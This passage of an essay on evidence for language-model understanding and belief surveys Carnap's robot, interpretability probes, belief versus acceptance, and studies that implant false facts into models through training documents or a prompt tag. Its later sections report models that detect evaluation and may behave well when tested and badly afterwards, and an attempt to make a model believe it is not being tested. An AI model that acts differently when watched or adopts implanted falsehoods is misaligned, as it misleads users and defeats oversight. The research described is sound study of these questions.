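Such questions also show where a speaker's understanding of a word is incomplete. Karl has probably never decided whether to call a creature halfway between a man and a dog a "Mensch" (human being), and Carnap says he therefore doesn't completely understand his own word. If a model hesitates over cases like this, that doesn't show that it understands the word less well than Karl does.

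For Carnap, what a word means to a speaker depends on the speaker's dispositions, which are how the speaker would respond in all possible cases. He describes two ways to discover a disposition (*Philosophical Studies*, pp. 42–43). To find out how quickly a car can accelerate at 10 miles an hour, we can drive it and see, which he calls the behavioristic method, or study the engine and calculate, which he calls structure analysis. Nobody knew enough about the human brain to use structure analysis on Karl, so Carnap turned to a robot whose blueprint we have.

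The robot looks at an object or reads a description of one, and answers yes, no or neither when asked whether a word applies. An investigator could test one object after another, or she could use the robot's blueprint and the laws of physics to calculate how it would respond to any object, including one that doesn't exist, such as a unicorn. Carnap calls the second method structure analysis. On page 44, he describes it as "more powerful than the behavioristic method" because it can give a general answer about what a word means to the robot and, in favourable circumstances, a complete one. Rival rules can fit any finite set of answers, but a complete answer would show which rule the robot follows. For example, the investigator could find out whether the robot had the forty-cabbage rule without showing it a sentence with forty-one cabbages.

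But structure analysis still establishes only a set of responses here. On Carnap's definition, two robots with different blueprints and the same responses would mean the same by their words, even if one of them worked like Block's machine of stored conversations.

Researchers who have a language model's weights (the settings that training produced) have its complete blueprint. In practice, though, the only sure way to calculate its response to a sentence is to run the model on that sentence, which is the behavioristic method again. Allen uses this method in *Carnap's Robot Redux* when he turns a language model into a version of the robot. He gives the model a definition and a description of an individual, and asks whether the definition applies. To get Carnap's general answer, researchers need a much shorter account of what the weights do.

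### From computations to beliefs

David Chalmers's proposed thought logging would analyse a system's structure to find out what it believes and wants, and how it would respond. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) takes the idea from Lewis's 1974 reply to Davidson. Davidson's interpreter has to work out what a speaker believes, wants and means from behaviour alone, whereas Lewis's may use every physical fact about the speaker. For an AI system, Chalmers replaces the physical facts with computational ones, including its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and adds relevant facts about its environment.

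A log of what a system represents must show how its active concepts are combined, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". The log must also distinguish beliefs from goals, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war. In Chalmers's example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, then the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

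Chalmers draws on two principles to work out what a model's activations represent. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about. For example, a group of units that becomes active when there is a cat in the picture may represent cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. Neither seems sufficient, because the first works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the second often leaves several interpretations open. Probes mostly provide evidence about what information a state carries, while experiments that change activations and measure the effect on the model's answers provide evidence about how the state is used.

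Chalmers acknowledges that this is a long way off. Most probes cover only the propositions that researchers thought of, and they don't obviously extend to goals. A complete log may also be impossible, because a system that believes a sentence arguably also believes every "or" sentence that contains it. The log for our model would have to include the sentence about Vienna and ytterbium. He suggests recording only the judgements that are active at a given time.

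His proposal doesn't do without behaviour. Outputs are among the computational facts, and the principle about use relies on them.

### The mechanisms behind an answer

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply structure analysis directly to understanding. They start from the view that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect, and they distinguish three levels of understanding by what a model's mechanisms connect.

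*Conceptual* understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers amplified this direction and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

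*State-of-the-world* understanding connects concepts into facts, such as the bridge being in San Francisco. It can also involve tracking changes, as the model trained on lists of Othello moves does with the board.

*Principled* understanding connects many facts through a rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorized the sums it had seen and failed on others. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it represented each number as a rotation and added the rotations, so that a total above 112 went past the starting point.

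Beckmann and Queloz argue that behaviour can't reveal which kind of mechanism a model is using, because it uses many at once. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. Other mechanisms may also override a sound one. Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that handles the logical form of arguments correctly, yet the models were less likely to accept a valid argument if it had absurd premises, such as that all vegetations are institutions.

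Behavioural tests are stronger than that suggests. The new sums did expose the network that had only memorized, and the absurd premises exposed the interference. But the internal evidence added something in both cases. Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the general mechanism had formed before accuracy on new sums peaked. The answers alone would not have shown how much the network had already learned.

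### Belief or mere acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think this kind of research starts in the wrong place. Their main example is the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it for practical purposes. A traveller may plan as if her train will be late, allowing an extra hour for the connection, without believing it will be. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across situations, while what we accept depends on what is at stake.

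A truth probe could easily confuse what a model believes with what it merely accepts. Something a model merely accepts would also influence its answers, could come up in many subjects and would have to be fairly coherent, so it could come close to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief. Friedman and Duede say that to tell the difference, we have to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does. They would also vary its training and instructions, the kind of request, the tools it can use and the conversation so far. The tests should be *severe*, meaning that a system without the ability being tested would almost certainly fail them.

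The argument comes from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through distortions in their own electric fields. Researchers studying how the fish avoid jamming each other applied signals to the whole body. They learned from watching the fish hunt that signals from prey affect only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to a similarly small area, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

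In one of the studies that Friedman and Duede recommend, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed whether they chose disposable or reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this is useful to know even if the models have no beliefs. It is less clear whether the finding helps separate belief from acceptance. We would expect a belief that responds to evidence to shift after a model reads research, but a shift after a debate could be a change in either belief or acceptance.

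Defenders of internal evidence can reply that researchers could use a probe while varying the stakes. If a model allowed extra time for the connection but a well-tested probe still gave "The train will be late" a low score, that would be good evidence of acceptance without belief. Friedman and Duede object to probes as researchers have used them so far, and they say that designing suitable data would be a research task in itself. Behavioural tests have a matching weakness, because a system could keep acting on something it doesn't believe throughout every test anyone thinks of.

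The distinction also matters less for understanding than for belief. The traveller must understand "The train will be late" to plan around it, whether or not she believes it.

### If there is nothing more to find

Interpretationists think that behaviour can settle some of these questions. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain the view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. On this view, if a system's behaviour is sufficiently complex and is best explained by crediting it with beliefs and desires, then it has them, whatever is going on inside.

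*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) discusses cases where a model makes up a name and uses it to refer to something. It says that crediting the model with beliefs, desires and intentions explains this behaviour more easily than describing its implementation does, and that interpretationists should take this as direct evidence that models have these states. The same test attributes beliefs to people but not to apples. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses software agents built on language models, including one whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. That agent's behaviour is also easy to explain in terms of what it wants and believes.

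An interpretationist can reply to Beckmann and Queloz that we credit people with beliefs without checking their neurons, and that people also use a mixture of shortcuts. Block's machine is a harder case, because the interpretationist has to either accept that it has beliefs or explain what its behaviour lacks.

In practice the two sides may disagree less than this suggests. Like Carnap, an interpretationist can welcome structure analysis as a way to find out what a system would do in cases nobody has tried. The two sides still disagree about systems that would behave identically in every case, but no one observing real models can know that any two of them would.

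Goldstein and Levinstein are undecided whether language models meet the interpretationist standard. One doubt is that a system that only produces text has few ways to act. They reply that we would readily credit a person with beliefs even if her whole life took place in text. They also cite games in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. After playing the player who receives offers, ChatGPT-3 tended to make higher offers as the proposer. They leave open whether models behave consistently enough for goals to be the best explanation.

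### Implanting false facts

Researchers can test both kinds of evidence on the same models by trying to make those models believe something false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this to Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false facts, usually implanting one at a time. Some were blatantly false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, or false reports of events from before or after the model's training cutoff.

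The study compared three methods. The first put the fact in the model's instructions, using the most persuasive of 20 prompts. The second edited the model's weights directly, one short claim at a time, much as Meng and colleagues had done to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The third trained the model on 40,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were already known to be true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

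Another model then judged whether the answers fitted the false fact or the true one. For example, to test the false fact that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking for its real opinion, by having it look for errors in a text that stated the false fact, and by having a second model argue with it over four turns.

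For the internal evidence, the researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. They also designed a stricter test for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained a probe to separate true from false on all but one of these topics and tested it on the one left out. If this *adversarial* probe failed to detect a false fact, the model was representing that fact much as it represented true ones.

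Direct editing did badly across the board. The other two methods compare as follows.

| Test | Fact in the instructions | Fact from training documents |
|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Model mostly used it | Model mostly used it |
| Direct challenge | Model often gave it up | Model mostly kept it |
| Ordinary truth probe | Mostly classified it as true | Mostly classified it as true |
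| Adversarial probe | Detected that it was false | Detected most, but missed the most plausible |

Blatantly false claims were the main exception. A model trained to treat the inverse cube law as true used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Behaviour and internal evidence agreed best on the most plausible facts from training documents, which survived the challenges and mostly went unflagged by both probes. They disagreed on the facts in the instructions, which the ordinary probe did not flag but the model often dropped when challenged directly. The probe may have been detecting what the model accepted for the purposes of the conversation, which is the mistake Friedman and Duede warn about. The adversarial probe did detect a difference, but only because the researchers had built it to find one.

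Behaviour also sometimes suggested belief when the probe did not. Models usually defended the subtle technical errors they had learned from documents, yet the adversarial probe could still distinguish these errors from true statements. Slocum and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the models disbelieved the errors. Their artificial documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on some trace of that difference.

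The study is about belief, but it also gives a clear example of a model understanding a claim without believing it. A model that uses the false claim "Cakes normally bake at 450°F" to work out a bakery's budget, then drops the claim when someone objects, has understood it well enough to draw consequences from it.

### One model for any false fact

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the benefits of training without a new training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. Then they put new false facts in the tag. For example, they stated that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked the model roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is.

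An answer counted as a success only if it followed the false fact without mentioning the tag as its source. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. That rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000.

The internal evidence came from a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words that the model is inclined to produce. The test counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" came up while the model processed the false fact. In the original model, these words came up much more often than when there was no false fact, but in the newly trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. However, when a user pushed back, the new model gave up its facts more readily than models trained separately on each one. The internal measure therefore again gave a more favourable result than the challenges did. Because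 it counts only certain words, it could miss other ways a model might register that something is false.

A measure can become unreliable when a model is trained to improve it. In a further experiment, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag, and its scores improved. But the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the model may have learned only not to mention where the fact came from. The lens readings were more useful here because nobody had trained the model to improve them. Probes would lose this advantage if developers trained models against them.

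### Models that suspect a test

Answers to test questions are also unrepresentative if the model detects that it is being tested. Sutradhar and Roger cite *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) and warn that a model might behave well in evaluations and badly afterwards.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of an observer's conversations but in only 10% of ordinary ones. If it accepts a sentence 95% of the time when it is suspicious and 75% of the time otherwise, the observer will see it accept the sentence 91% of the time, while ordinary users will see it do so 77% of the time. The observer won't discover this difference by asking more questions of the same kind.

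There is little reason to expect a model to respond differently to "Vienna is the capital of Austria" when it suspects it is being tested. A difference is more likely for sensitive subjects, or for hard questions that a model might work on more carefully if it thought someone was grading the answer. Even then, the possibility of a difference weakens conclusions about what the model believes more than conclusions about what it understands. A model has to understand a question to adjust its answer to suit an examiner, and a model that works carefully only in tests has still shown that it *can* understand the question.

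Implanting facts might help if it could make a model believe that it was not being tested. Sutradhar and Roger tried this in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. Putting text in their tag didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in the ordinary instructions or rewriting the scenario. They don't claim that the model believed what it was told about its situation, since a model that was just going along with it would behave the same way.

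Researchers can also read a model's activations while it does its normal work, without asking a question that might arouse suspicion. But they usually develop probes on lists of test sentences, so they would have to check that the probes still work elsewhere.

### What a probe needs from behaviour, and what it adds

The work on lie detectors showed that researchers usually need a model's answers to check what a probe measures. For example, if a model believes the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", a probe for what the model *believes* should classify that sentence as true. Without the model's answers, this would look like an error by the probe.

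Behaviour can also show that a probe detects something other than what it was meant to. In the study of implanted facts, the ordinary truth probe seemed to work until the researchers compared its results with the model's behaviour under challenge. Experiments that alter activations depend on behaviour too. Claude's answers changed when researchers altered the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, which is evidence that the direction helps produce those answers and isn't just a by-product.

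Suppose researchers have done all this for a probe that identifies the city and the country in sentences with "is the capital of". On hundreds of invented pairs, in both orders, the probe agrees with a model's answers, and swapping the two representations swaps the answers. Unlike questions, the probe can then show how the model interprets a sentence that it refuses to discuss or gives confused answers about. The researchers can also check whether one mechanism handles all the pairs. If it does, they have something like Carnap's general answer, and premise 3 of the argument has direct support for new sentences of this form.

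A probe that works on sentences about invented countries might fail on "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel", because the model's training on the political dispute over the city may affect its activations.

### When the two kinds of evidence agree or conflict

Suppose an observer gives a model a 50% chance of understanding sentences like "Austria is the capital of Vienna". The behavioural test is a varied set of questions, which a model passes 90% of the time if it understands and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The internal test is the probe just described, with an experiment to check that the model uses what the probe finds. A model passes this test 80% of the time if it understands and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the two tests give wrong results for unrelated reasons, the probabilities that the model understands are as follows.

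| Behaviour | Internal test | Chance that the model understands | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 96% | Both tests miss the same gap |
| Pass | Fail | 40% | Memorized answers or shortcuts |
| Fail | Pass | 53% | The probe finds something else |
| Fail | Fail | 3% | Both tests are unsuitable |

If a model passes both the behavioural and the internal tests, the main danger is that both miss the same problem. When Slocum and colleagues put facts in a model's instructions, the model passed the related tasks and the ordinary probe, and it took a different kind of test to show how shallow the belief was. A model could also understand every sentence the researchers tried and still have an odd rule for a subject they left out.

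If the answers are good but the internal test fails, the model may be relying on memory or on shortcuts that will fail on other questions. It may also understand the sentences but represent them in a form nobody looked for. For example, researchers using simple probes at first failed to find a model's representation of the Othello board when they looked for black and white discs, but succeeded when they looked for "mine" and "yours". Asking the model more unusual questions would help to decide between these explanations. An interpretationist would say that if the model kept answering them well, there would be no further question about whether it understands.

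The opposite conflict, in which the model answers poorly but passes an internal test, is the hardest to interpret. The model may understand the sentence but refuse to answer, or have trouble with the language of the question. Other mechanisms may be overriding a sound one, as with the absurd premises. Or the probe may have found a representation that the model uses for something else. The observer can change the wording or let the model reason in writing. If the model then answers correctly, the first behavioural test was at fault.

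Failing both the behavioural test and the probe is strong evidence against understanding only if the tests suited the model. A model tested in a language it handles poorly might fail to interpret the sentence at all, leaving nothing for the probe to find, but it could still understand the same sentence in English.

All four figures depend on the tests being independent. If researchers had fitted the probe to the model's own answers to the same questions, the model would pass the probe test whenever its answers were good. The chance that a model passing both tests understands would then be only 75%, the same as for a model judged on its answers alone.
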